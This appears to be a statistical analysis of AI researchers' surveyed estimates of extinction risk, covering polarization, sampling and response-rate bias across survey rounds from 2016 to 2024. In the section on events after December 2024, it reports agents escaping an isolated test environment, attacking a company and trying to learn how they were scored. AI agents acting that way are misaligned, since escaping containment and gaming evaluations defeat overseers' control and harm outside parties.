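The interval for the pooled mean assumes a standard deviation of 24 points in both years, about what the separate 2023 questions imply. The 2024 spread could have been wider, but other figures in Portfolio limit how much wider: 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. With a mean of 18.2%, the standard deviation would be largest if everyone below 10% answered 0, everyone between 10% and 25% answered 10, and the rest answered either 25 or 100. It would then be about 32 points, and the interval would run from −0.2 to +3.5. Real answers are unlikely to be so extreme, so the true interval is probably close to the one in the table.

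The interval for the share doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is the strongest evidence of a rise. The three rows are not independent evidence, though, because they all use the same people's answers to the extinction question. Like the intervals for 2022 to 2023, they also depend on respondents being a random sample of the field, which is harder to justify for a survey that only 10% of invitees answered.

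A different mix of questions could raise the pooled mean even if nobody had changed their mind. If AI Impacts had shown the three questions equally often in 2024, the 2023 opinions would have given a pooled mean of 16.7%, barely different from the actual 2023 mean. If it had shown the loss-of-control question to half of the respondents and each of the other two to a quarter, the mean would have been 17.4%, and the mix would explain about half of the apparent rise. To explain all of it, roughly two-thirds of respondents would have needed to see the loss-of-control question. The mix cannot explain the rise on the extinction question alone, which was slightly larger than the pooled rise.

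Average estimates therefore probably rose between October 2023 and December 2024, most likely by a point or two. A rise of five points would be hard to reconcile with these figures.

### Whether the fall on the outcome question lasted

The mean probability of an "extremely bad" result on the outcome question fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while answers to the direct questions barely changed. The 2024 result would help to explain why, but Portfolio and Smartmania both omit it. The increases on the direct questions can't substitute for it, because answers to the two kinds of question had already diverged between 2022 and 2023.

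The useful figures to compare are the mean and the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance. That share was 48% in 2022 and 38% in 2023. The median helps little because it was 5% in the 2016 round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), and again in 2022 and 2023.

If AI Impacts kept the 2023 question order in 2024, a mean near 9% would favour the explanation that the format or order of the questions caused the fall, while a return towards 14% would count against it. In the latter case, researchers might have been temporarily more optimistic about life after HLMI in 2023, or the 2023 sample might have been unusual.

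### Support for safety research

In every round, AI Impacts has asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with now. The share of respondents who wanted it to have higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. The margin of error on the latest change would be 2.8 percentage points even if every respondent answered the question, so the two-point rise could be chance. The four-point rise since 2022 is about the most that chance could plausibly produce.

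Most of the increase came long before ChatGPT. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, also found that 68% of machine learning researchers wanted AI safety to have more priority. That survey defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better aligned with what their operators want, which may have drawn more support than ESPAI's description would have. If the two questions are roughly comparable, support rose by nearly twenty points between 2016 and 2019 and has barely changed since. The same paper gives the 2016 share as 47% instead of 49%, but the pattern is the same.

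Researchers answer this question relative to the current amount of safety research, so a flat line doesn't mean they want the same amount as before. Someone who wanted more in 2022, then saw governments and companies increase funding, would have to want a still higher level in 2024 to give the same answer. The question also can't measure growing worry among people who had already chosen "much more".

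### Concern about named scenarios

Respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024 the highest ratings went to problems with information, according to Portfolio. 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% said so of each of three other scenarios: dangerous groups gaining powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and growing inequality.

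Fewer respondents were concerned about the scenarios closest to the direct questions, with 46% reporting substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals and 43% about AI that causes a catastrophe. These shares are still well above the 26% who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a one-in-four chance. Many researchers evidently think a danger can deserve serious concern without being likely.

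The ratings are less useful for measuring change. For each of eleven scenarios in the 2023 survey, AI Impacts reported that at least a third of participants saw substantial or extreme concern. The 2024 figures are all above a third, but they would be even if concern had risen or fallen by several points. They do show that the deepfake scenario worried far more researchers than the catastrophe scenario did. A general question about "concern over AI" would therefore mostly measure worries that have little to do with extinction.

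### A nearer date for HLMI

Respondents again predicted that HLMI would arrive sooner. The combined forecast gives a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 round.

| Round | Mean, extinction question | Median, extinction question | Want more safety research | 50% chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | not asked | not asked | 49% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 15.7% | 5% | 68% | 2060 |
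| 2023 | 16.2% | 5% | 70% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 18.3% | 10% | 72% | 2042 |

Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 round and AI Impacts gives 2060, but the difference is too small to matter here. The expected wait fell by six years, from about 24 years in 2023 to 18 in 2024, and only a little over one year of that drop is due to the passage of time.

The date for automating all occupations also moved, from 2116 to 2098. That is still 56 years after HLMI, even though machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Portfolio says the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so wide and attributes part of it to differences in definition and wording.

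The survey gives little support to the idea that earlier expected dates made researchers more worried, because estimates of catastrophe rose more in the period when the dates moved less. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait fell by about a third and the mean on the extinction question rose by half a point. Between 2023 and 2024, the wait fell by a quarter and the mean rose by two points. A link is still possible, because the small 2022 sample may have obscured a larger rise in the first period, and people may take a year or more to work out what a nearer date implies.

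### What had not yet happened in December 2024

The 2024 answers predate the AI systems and incidents of 2025 and 2026. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how businesses were using AI agents to answer email, edit documents and make sales calls by September 2026, when AI Impacts published the results. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Smartmania reports that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, mainly to find out how they were being scored. Early in September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

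None of the 1,580 researchers could have taken these events into account, so the survey can't show whether they would give higher estimates now. The small rise between 2023 and 2024 is a poor basis for guessing.

The timing of the publication also brought two different 10% figures into the news in the same month. The figure in the L.A. Times headline is from Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. The survey's 10% is the median answer of a large group in December 2024 to a broader question, which also counts disempowerment and outcomes after the next ten years. A researcher who shared Hubinger's view would therefore have to answer that question with a number at least as high as his, and probably higher.

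## Testing whether researchers polarized

AI researchers disagreed widely about catastrophe both before and after ChatGPT. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalysed the public data from the 2023 round and found that answers to the extinction question ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%.

Polarization is a growing distance between people's views, so a field can stay deeply divided for ten years without polarizing. A field can also start near consensus, polarize quickly and still be less divided than AI research was in 2023. Testing for polarization therefore takes at least two surveys, because a single survey only measures how far apart people are at one time.

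### Three tests for polarization

The simplest test is whether the spread of answers grew, as measured by the standard deviation or interquartile range. A second is whether the share of respondents at each end of the scale grew. A third is whether the average answers of different groups, such as academics and company researchers, moved apart.

Averages can hide a split completely. In this invented example, nine researchers answer the extinction question in two rounds:

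| | Answers (%) | Mean | Median | Interquartile range | Standard deviation | At 0–1% | At 25% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 5, 10, 10, 15, 15, 15, 20, 20, 25 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 6.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second round | 0, 0, 0, 5, 15, 25, 30, 30, 30 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 13.9 | 3 | 4 |

The researchers' estimates spread out between the two rounds. The standard deviation more than doubled, although the mean and median stayed the same. In the second round, three researchers saw no risk and four put it at 25% or more.

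Comparing groups can reveal a split that the other tests miss. Suppose three academics answer 0%, 20% and 25%, and three company researchers answer 5%, 10% and 30%, so both groups average 15%. In the next round, the academics answer 0%, 5% and 10%, and the company researchers answer 20%, 25% and 30%. The six answers are the same as before, so the spread and the share at either end have not changed, but the group averages are now 5% and 25%.

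### Correcting for the floor at zero

When most answers are low, a rise in average concern can increase the standard deviation and look like polarization. One researcher who becomes more worried may go from 1% to 3%, while another may go from 25% to 50%. The answers spread out even if everyone revises by a similar factor.

A common remedy is to convert each probability into *log-odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 10% becomes 10 ÷ 90, or 0.11. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, here −2.20. Below, five invented researchers each triple their odds:

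| | | | | | | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 20.0 points |
| Second answer | 2.9% | 13.6% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 29.1 points |
| Log-odds of first answer | −4.60 | −2.94 | −2.20 | −1.10 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Log-odds of second answer | −3.50 | −1.85 | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.76 |

The standard deviation of the percentages rises by almost half. On the log-odds scale, all five people's estimates rise by 1.10, the natural logarithm of 3, so their standard deviation doesn't change.

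Log-odds are undefined for answers of 0% or 100%, so the analyst has to replace them with nearby values. Treating a zero as 0.1% instead of 1% moves it by 2.3 on the log-odds scale, slightly more than the distance between 10% and 50%. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 0% chance, so it is safer to count the zeros separately and use log-odds for the rest.

Converting to log-odds also requires each respondent's answer. With only a published mean and standard deviation, one can make a rougher correction by dividing the standard deviation by the largest value possible for that mean. For a mean of m%, the maximum is √(m × (100 − m)), which occurs when everyone answers either 0% or 100%. This correction removes only part of the effect. In the example above, the ratio still rises from 52% to 62%.

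### The spread of answers since 2022

Grace and colleagues report the spread of answers to both direct questions that AI Impacts asked in 2022 and 2023. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Question | Round | Interquartile range | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2022 | 19 points | 22.1 points | 61% |
| Extinction | 2023 | 19 points | 23 points | 62% |
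| Loss-of-control | 2022 | 29 points | 26.2 points | 65% |
| Loss-of-control | 2023 | 29 points | 26 points | 66% |

None of these measures suggests that researchers' estimates moved further apart in the months around ChatGPT's release. The unchanged interquartile ranges are weaker evidence than they look, because quartiles, like medians, tend to stay at round numbers.

The standard deviations are more sensitive, but the small 2022 sample limits them too. If the real answers were distributed like the 100 invented ones in the discussion of the 2024 median, the 95% interval for the change in standard deviation on the extinction question would run from about −3.5 to +5.3 points. The spread could therefore have grown by nearly a quarter without being detected.

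On the outcome question, the average probabilities of "extremely good" and "extremely bad" both fell slightly. If ChatGPT had divided researchers between these two extremes, both averages should have risen. Researchers could still have split over milder outcomes, with some moving towards "on balance good" and others towards "on balance bad".

For the 2024 round, Portfolio gives shares but no measure of spread. Across the three direct questions, the share of respondents who gave estimates below 10% fell from about 53% in 2023 to 49% in 2024. Two-sided polarization would require more respondents within that shrinking group to give estimates at or near zero. This could have happened, but the rise in the shares above 10% is evidence only of movement towards greater concern.

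### Individual answers from 2016, 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts published charts of the answers to the 2016 and 2022 outcome questions, in which each column shows one respondent's probabilities for the five outcomes. The columns are sorted by the probability of "extremely bad", which shows which respondents account for the averages. The most visible difference is that the share of respondents giving "extremely bad" at least 50% rose from 3% to 9%. Even if only half of the 352 respondents in 2016 answered the question, the 95% interval for the rise would be about 2.5 to 9.5 percentage points.

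The share of researchers giving high estimates grew, while the median stayed at 5%. This would count as polarization only if the share who gave "extremely bad" no chance had also grown, and AI Impacts gives no figure for that share in 2016. The growth came before ChatGPT and doesn't seem to have lasted on this question, since high estimates had become rarer by 2023.

In 2022 the mean for "extremely good" was 24% and the median was 10%, so a minority of very hopeful researchers raised the mean, just as a worried minority raised the mean for "extremely bad".

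The 2023 answers are public, so anyone can test them for polarization against another round. Kauk used a suitable method, the *Brown–Forsythe test*, to compare the 1,321 researchers with 241 language models that answered the same question. The test measures how far each answer is from its own group's median and checks whether those distances are larger in one group than in the other. The standard deviation was 23 points for the researchers and 4.6 for the models. Kauk warns that AI systems may therefore convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. The same test on the researchers' answers from 2022 and 2023 would show whether disagreement grew.

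### The distance between groups

In 2023 the differences between groups of respondents were small. On the outcome question, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% in every group that Grace and colleagues compared. On the extinction question, the median was 5% in both universities and industry. It was 10% among researchers who took their first degree in Asia, against 5% among those who studied in North America or Europe. It was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it.

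The largest of these gaps is five points, while the middle half of all answers spans 19 points. Most of the disagreement is therefore between people in the same group. Where a researcher works or studied does little to predict their estimate, though the industry group combines the leading AI companies with many others.

Testing for polarization between groups requires answers broken down by the same groups in at least two rounds. The 2022 round is a poor baseline because only 149 people answered the extinction question. Splitting them into two equal groups would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points on the difference between the group means.

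### Hope and fear in the same person

Among respondents in 2023, AI Impacts writes, "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". Most didn't fit either of the two camps that polarization usually suggests, one expecting a wonderful future and the other a terrible one.

In that round, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, while 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely good" one.

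Out of every hundred respondents, 68 were net optimists and about 58 gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance. About 33 were in both groups, so more than half of the researchers who saw a substantial chance of catastrophe expected things to turn out well on balance.

AI Impacts also asked 671 respondents how far they thought concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. The answers followed a similar pattern, leaning towards scepticism about the concerns but not clustering at the two extremes. The most common answer was "to a large extent" (44%), followed by "somewhat" (29%). Only 11% chose "almost entirely" and 2% "hardly at all".

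### The preferred pace of progress

AI Impacts also asked respondents which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they did not need to worry that a cautious company or country would fall behind.

| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
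| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38.4% | 34% |

The 2024 figures come from Portfolio and add up to slightly less than 100%. Portfolio gives 34% for the two slower options combined, so the 25% was calculated by subtraction.

The share of researchers who wanted "much slower" progress nearly doubled, but the total share who preferred slower progress barely changed, from 34.7% to 34%. Apparently, some of those who had wanted somewhat slower progress were replaced by people who wanted much slower progress. Support for faster progress fell by four points. Polarization would require "much faster" to grow as well. That share was 15.6% in 2023, and it could have risen only if "somewhat faster" fell by more than four points. A one-sided move towards caution is the more natural reading.

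The rise in "much slower" answers is unlikely to be chance. The 95% interval for the rise would be about 2.6 to 5.8 points if everyone answered the question in both years, and about 1 to 7.4 if only a quarter did. The fall in support for faster progress is less certain, because it would exceed the margin of error in the full samples but not if only a quarter of respondents saw the question.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Comparing this with the 34% from December 2024 doesn't show that opinion swung, because ESPAI didn't offer stopping as an answer and asked what would make people optimistic rather than what they think should happen.

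### Field's survey of two worldviews

The best-known evidence for two camps comes from outside ESPAI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the beliefs behind their estimates. *P(doom)* is an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those invited had published papers at NeurIPS. Field also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 contacts from LinkedIn, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

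The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. Respondents rated nine statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from 42 interviews with AI experts by Vael Gates, a researcher who had asked them to respond to standard arguments about AI risk. Respondents then read a short text and rated the statements again. The mean ratings before the reading included these:

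| Statement | All | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
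| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that certain beliefs tended to occur together and grouped them into two worldviews. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to think it would have no goals of its own, misbehaving systems could be turned off, and others exaggerated the risks. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an *uncontrollable agent* expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, gave more weight to safety, and were more likely to work on safety.

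These clusters show which beliefs go together, which doesn't mean that the experts fall into two camps. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The spread of answers doesn't suggest two camps either. The standard deviation would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed with a statement and half had strongly disagreed, and 1.41 if answers had been spread evenly over the five options. For the nine statements, it was between 1.03 and 1.32.

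The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large, but the safety group was very small. Every mean in the safety column is a multiple of one-seventh (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7, for example), so the column probably represents seven respondents. If one of them had answered 5 instead of 1, the mean would have risen by more than half a point. Field also recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship, which made a gap likely.

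Familiarity with safety research differed too. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of *instrumental convergence* or had only heard the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. A third of respondents knew equally little about the AI alignment problem, the most basic of the four safety concepts. All of them knew something about machine learning algorithms, and 98% did about logistic regression, a standard statistical method. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it.)

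The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety concepts. Field concludes that better explanation of the basic ideas could help reduce the disagreement. The ESPAI medians fit that view, at 9% for people who had thought more about the question and 5% for those who had thought less. But both findings could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some make it their career.

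Field ran the survey only once, so it can't show whether the worldviews were growing apart. The objections behind the statements predate ChatGPT, since Gates conducted the interviews in 2022, starting in March. A second survey with the same nine statements and many more safety researchers could show whether the beliefs had become more closely linked or the groups had moved further apart.

### Famous researchers and the wider field

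Researchers look far more polarized in public debate than in the surveys. Field opens by contrasting the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who considers it effectively zero.

In September 2026, warnings from people in the leading laboratories added to the impression of a split. Jacob Coxon resigned after three years on the initial training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Within two days, Zeteo had listed nine experts giving similar warnings.

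Others gave numerical estimates. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his estimate "ridiculously high". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two higher estimates, from Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams.

| Researcher | Estimate | Event and conditions |
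|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | effectively 0% | existential catastrophe |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | extinction |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, as reported | extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
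| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% | existential catastrophe |

All of these estimates except Yampolskiy's fall within the 0% to 70% range that covered the middle 90% of answers to the extinction question in 2023. Nanda's estimate is close to the middle of the field, since about half of the 2024 respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Williams's estimate is more unusual than it looks, because it places all of the risk within three years.

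Editors and interviewers also have little reason to seek out a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and isn't sure. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed 22 interviews with current and former laboratory staff and had published 12 of them when Smartmania reported on the series. Palisade acknowledges that the interviewees aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

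Sceptics also speak publicly, sometimes to criticize the surveys themselves. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine learning researcher Tim van Erven says he regrets taking part in the AI Impacts survey. He objects that it focuses too much on extinction without specifying a mechanism and draws attention away from more urgent harms. Katja Grace replies that at least one survey should establish whether most researchers consider existential risk a concern.

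Public warnings can increase without more people becoming worried. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, some of the September 2026 warnings came from people saying openly what they already believed. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is a clearer case of a changed view. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

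## Checking whether different people answered

A survey average can change even if nobody changes their mind. Each ESPAI round collects answers from a new set of people, so the mean can move between rounds for three reasons:

- Researchers revise their estimates.
- New authors enter the field and replace others who have left or stopped publishing.
- The field stays the same, but a different part of it replies.

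When newcomers replace researchers who leave, the field's opinion changes even if nobody changes their mind, but a difference in who answers the survey changes only the survey's result.

In their preprint on the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues report that respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years, so about half of them had probably started after the 2016 round. This matters for estimates of catastrophe only if newcomers think differently from the people they replace, and in 2023 seniority had little effect on answers to the outcome question.

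### Splitting a change in the mean

If the respondents fall into groups, the overall mean is each group's mean multiplied by its share of the sample, added up. A change in the overall mean then has two parts:

- **Change within groups:** for each group, its average share over the two rounds times the change in its mean.
- **Change in group sizes:** for each group, the change in its share times its average mean over the two rounds.

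In this invented example, the groups are people who took their first degree in country A and people who took it in country B.

| | Share, first round | Mean, first round | Share, second round | Mean, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 30% | 30% | 32% |
| Country B | 80% | 10% | 70% | 11% |
| Everyone | 100% | 14% | 100% | 17.3% |

The overall mean rises by 3.3 points. Changes within groups account for 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 points, and changes in group sizes account for the other 0.10 × 31 − 0.10 × 10.5 = 2.05 points. More than half of the rise therefore comes from having more people from country A in the sample. A typical respondent's estimate went up by only one or two points.

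The method works best when people can't move between the groups, as when they are grouped by where they studied. If the groups were "worried" and "not worried", a researcher alarmed by ChatGPT would move from one to the other, and the calculation would count a real change of mind as a change in the sample. The method also can't show why a group's mean changed, because the people from country A in the second round may be different people from those in the first.

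### What differed between the rounds

The largest known change in the sample came in 2023, when the survey expanded from two venues to six. Of the 3,270 people who opened that year's survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 only at the four added venues. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups and found that their opinions were similar. For example, the two groups' forecasts for the automation of all occupations differed by about six years, while the whole sample's forecast moved by 48 years between 2022 and 2023.

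The added venues are also unlikely to have hidden a large rise in concern. If the mean on the extinction question had risen by five points among NeurIPS and ICML authors, from 15.7% to 20.7%, authors from the other venues would have needed a mean of about 10%, half as high, to bring the overall mean down to 16.2%.

The response rate has fallen in every round, from 21% in 2016 to 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The last two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 15% excludes addresses that failed. The 2023 rate was 14% of all the addresses AI Impacts wrote to.

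These rates are ordinary for a survey of this kind. Grace and colleagues cite Michael Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, where the median response rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. But the sample can still be biased if the people who reply hold different views from those who don't.

The 2024 analysis also excluded people the survey team had invited by mistake, who made up almost a quarter of those who replied. For 2023, Grace and colleagues list exclusions only for faulty answers. If the 2023 sample included people invited by mistake, the two rounds cover slightly different groups.

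Payment may also have affected who replied. In 2023 AI Impacts offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to a pilot group of about a thousand people and nothing to another group of the same size. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so $50 was generous for a doctoral student but perhaps not for a senior researcher at a technology company. AI Impacts has varied the amount over the years, so payment may have attracted a somewhat different mix of people in different rounds.

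### What the invitation gave away

AI Impacts keeps its invitations vague so that people's opinions about risk don't affect whether they reply. The 2023 letter described the topic as "the future of AI progress". But it named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to earlier rounds, so recipients could have found out more.

Katja Grace addresses this possibility in AI Impacts' FAQ. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Every combination had a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation, but she thinks she would have noticed a strong effect.

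Some people may also have left after seeing the questions. In 2023, 492 of the people who opened the survey (15%) answered nothing. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Even if all 492 would have answered 0% to the extinction question, including them would have lowered its mean only from 16.2% to 13.8%.

People who already know the survey will recognize its topic whatever the invitation says, and their number grows with each round. Grace writes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and that a few people wrote to check that their safety-minded colleagues had been invited. Others refuse because they disapprove. In 2024, AI Impacts offered people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

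### Comparing people who replied with people who didn't

In 2023 AI Impacts drew random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't, and looked up public information about them. It compared the two groups by gender, region, citations, the year they started a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or at a university.

According to the journal article's abstract, most groups responded at similar rates, but some differed considerably. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

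Such gaps distort the average only if the group's opinions also differ from everyone else's. Suppose a quarter of respondents worked in industry, which would mean that about 39% of everyone invited did. If industry researchers' mean on the extinction question were five points lower than everyone else's, weighting them by their share of those invited would lower the overall mean by 0.7 points. The actual difference may be smaller, since the median was 5% in both industry and academia.

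Women tended to give less extreme answers in both directions, but they made up only about a tenth of either sample, so the shortage of women can't have changed the average much. The shortage of people from Asia probably lowered the average, because respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median answer to the extinction question than the others did. They also expected HLMI eleven years earlier. But they gave a higher median probability to "extremely good" outcomes too, 15% against 10%, so they weren't simply more pessimistic.

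A change in this regional mix alone could have produced the half-point rise between 2022 and 2023. If Asian-educated researchers' share of the sample grew by ten percentage points when AI Impacts added the new venues, and their mean estimate was five points above everyone else's, the overall mean would have risen by half a point. A shift of that size is too small to have hidden a large change.

These comparisons can miss a difference in response rates between worried and unworried researchers, because public records don't list people's opinions about AI risk. Suppose 20% of researchers are worried about catastrophe and 27% of them reply, while only 12% of the other researchers do. The overall response rate is then 15%, but worried researchers make up 36% of the respondents. If worried people are equally common at universities and in companies, among men and women, and in every region, all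 these groups will reply at the same rate, so comparing them won't reveal that worried researchers are overrepresented.

Comparing early and late replies might show whether non-respondents hold different opinions. AI Impacts sends at least four reminders, and in 2022 they roughly doubled the response rate. People who reply only after the last reminder almost didn't reply, so if their estimates were much lower than those of people who replied at once, non-respondents' estimates would probably be lower still. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring what difference it makes.

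### When non-response spoils a comparison over time

Suppose that 15% of the people invited in 2023 replied, with a mean of 16.2% on the extinction question, and that the other 85% would have had a mean of 8%. The mean for everyone would have been:

0.15 × 16.2 + 0.85 × 8 = 9.2%

The published figure would then have been almost twice the true one. The 8% is invented, because nobody knows what the non-respondents think. But there are so many of them that even a moderate difference in opinion has a large effect.

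This distorts a comparison between rounds only if the gap between respondents and non-respondents changes. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high still measures weight loss correctly. The next table extends the example to 2024, when 10% replied and their mean estimate was 18.3%.

| Non-respondents' mean in 2024 | Everyone in 2023 | Everyone in 2024 | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
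| 10.1% (gap still 8.2 points) | 9.2% | 10.9% | +1.7 points |
| 8% (no change) | 9.2% | 9.0% | −0.2 points |
| 12% (larger rise than respondents') | 9.2% | 12.6% | +3.4 points |

If the gap stayed constant, the true rise is close to the 2.1 points the survey measured. If non-respondents' estimates instead stayed at 8%, the field as a whole became very slightly less worried.

The fall in the response rate could account for the whole rise in the mean from 2023 to 2024. About fourteen of every hundred people AI Impacts wrote to replied in 2023, and about ten did in 2024. If those ten resemble ten of the earlier fourteen, and the four who stopped replying would have averaged 11%, the mean rises from 16.2% to 18.3% without anyone changing their mind. An average of 11% is not far from the others', given how widely researchers disagree. There is no direct evidence that less worried people were more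 likely to stop replying, and the opposite is also possible. But the 95% intervals for the 2024 results don't account for changes in who replied, so they understate the uncertainty about the rise.

By the same reasoning, a large hidden rise between 2022 and 2023 looks unlikely. The response rate fell only from 17% to 15%. The two people in every hundred invited who stopped replying would have had to give an average estimate of about 54% to lower a true mean of 20.7% to the observed 16.2%.

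Other surveys suggest that the same kinds of people tend not to respond each time. Respondents to Baobao Zhang's 2019 survey, much like those to the 2023 ESPAI, were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, and their work was cited less. If this pattern is stable, the difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents may be fairly stable too, which would make changes between surveys more trustworthy than the estimates in any single survey.

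### The charge that few people answered

Almost everyone in the 2023 survey considered an outcome as bad as extinction in two ways, though some readers assumed that only a handful of people had answered the questions about extinction. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace points out that the three direct questions were assigned at random and that 97% of participants also answered the outcome question.

Because questions were assigned at random, the people who saw each one were a fair sample of those who took the survey, but not necessarily of everyone invited, since 85% of invitees didn't take part.

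Grace also considers the worst case for people who left partway. She supposes that the 5% who didn't finish the 2023 survey were the least worried 5%, and that the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the direct question. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, and that answer is also 5%. A related concern is that people dropped out because they disapproved of a focus on existential risk. Grace thinks this misunderstands the survey, which also asks about everyday risks such as misinformation.

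Drop-outs are a bigger problem for the 2022 round, which only 73% of participants finished. If the other 27% were the least worried, the median for all participants would be at about the 32nd percentile of the answers AI Impacts received, which could well be below 5%.

This difference between the rounds could have hidden a rise in concern. Suppose that people who left early would have averaged 8% on the extinction question in both years. Including them would lower the 2022 mean from 15.7% to 13.6%, but the 2023 mean only from 16.2% to 15.8%, so the rise would be 2.2 points instead of 0.5. That is still within the 95% interval for the published change, but it would make the period around ChatGPT's release look much like the next one, with a small increase in each.

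### Whether people interested in AI risk dominate the sample

AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", the option for people with a particular interest in the subject. Grace uses this figure as a rough upper limit on the share of AI safety researchers in the sample.

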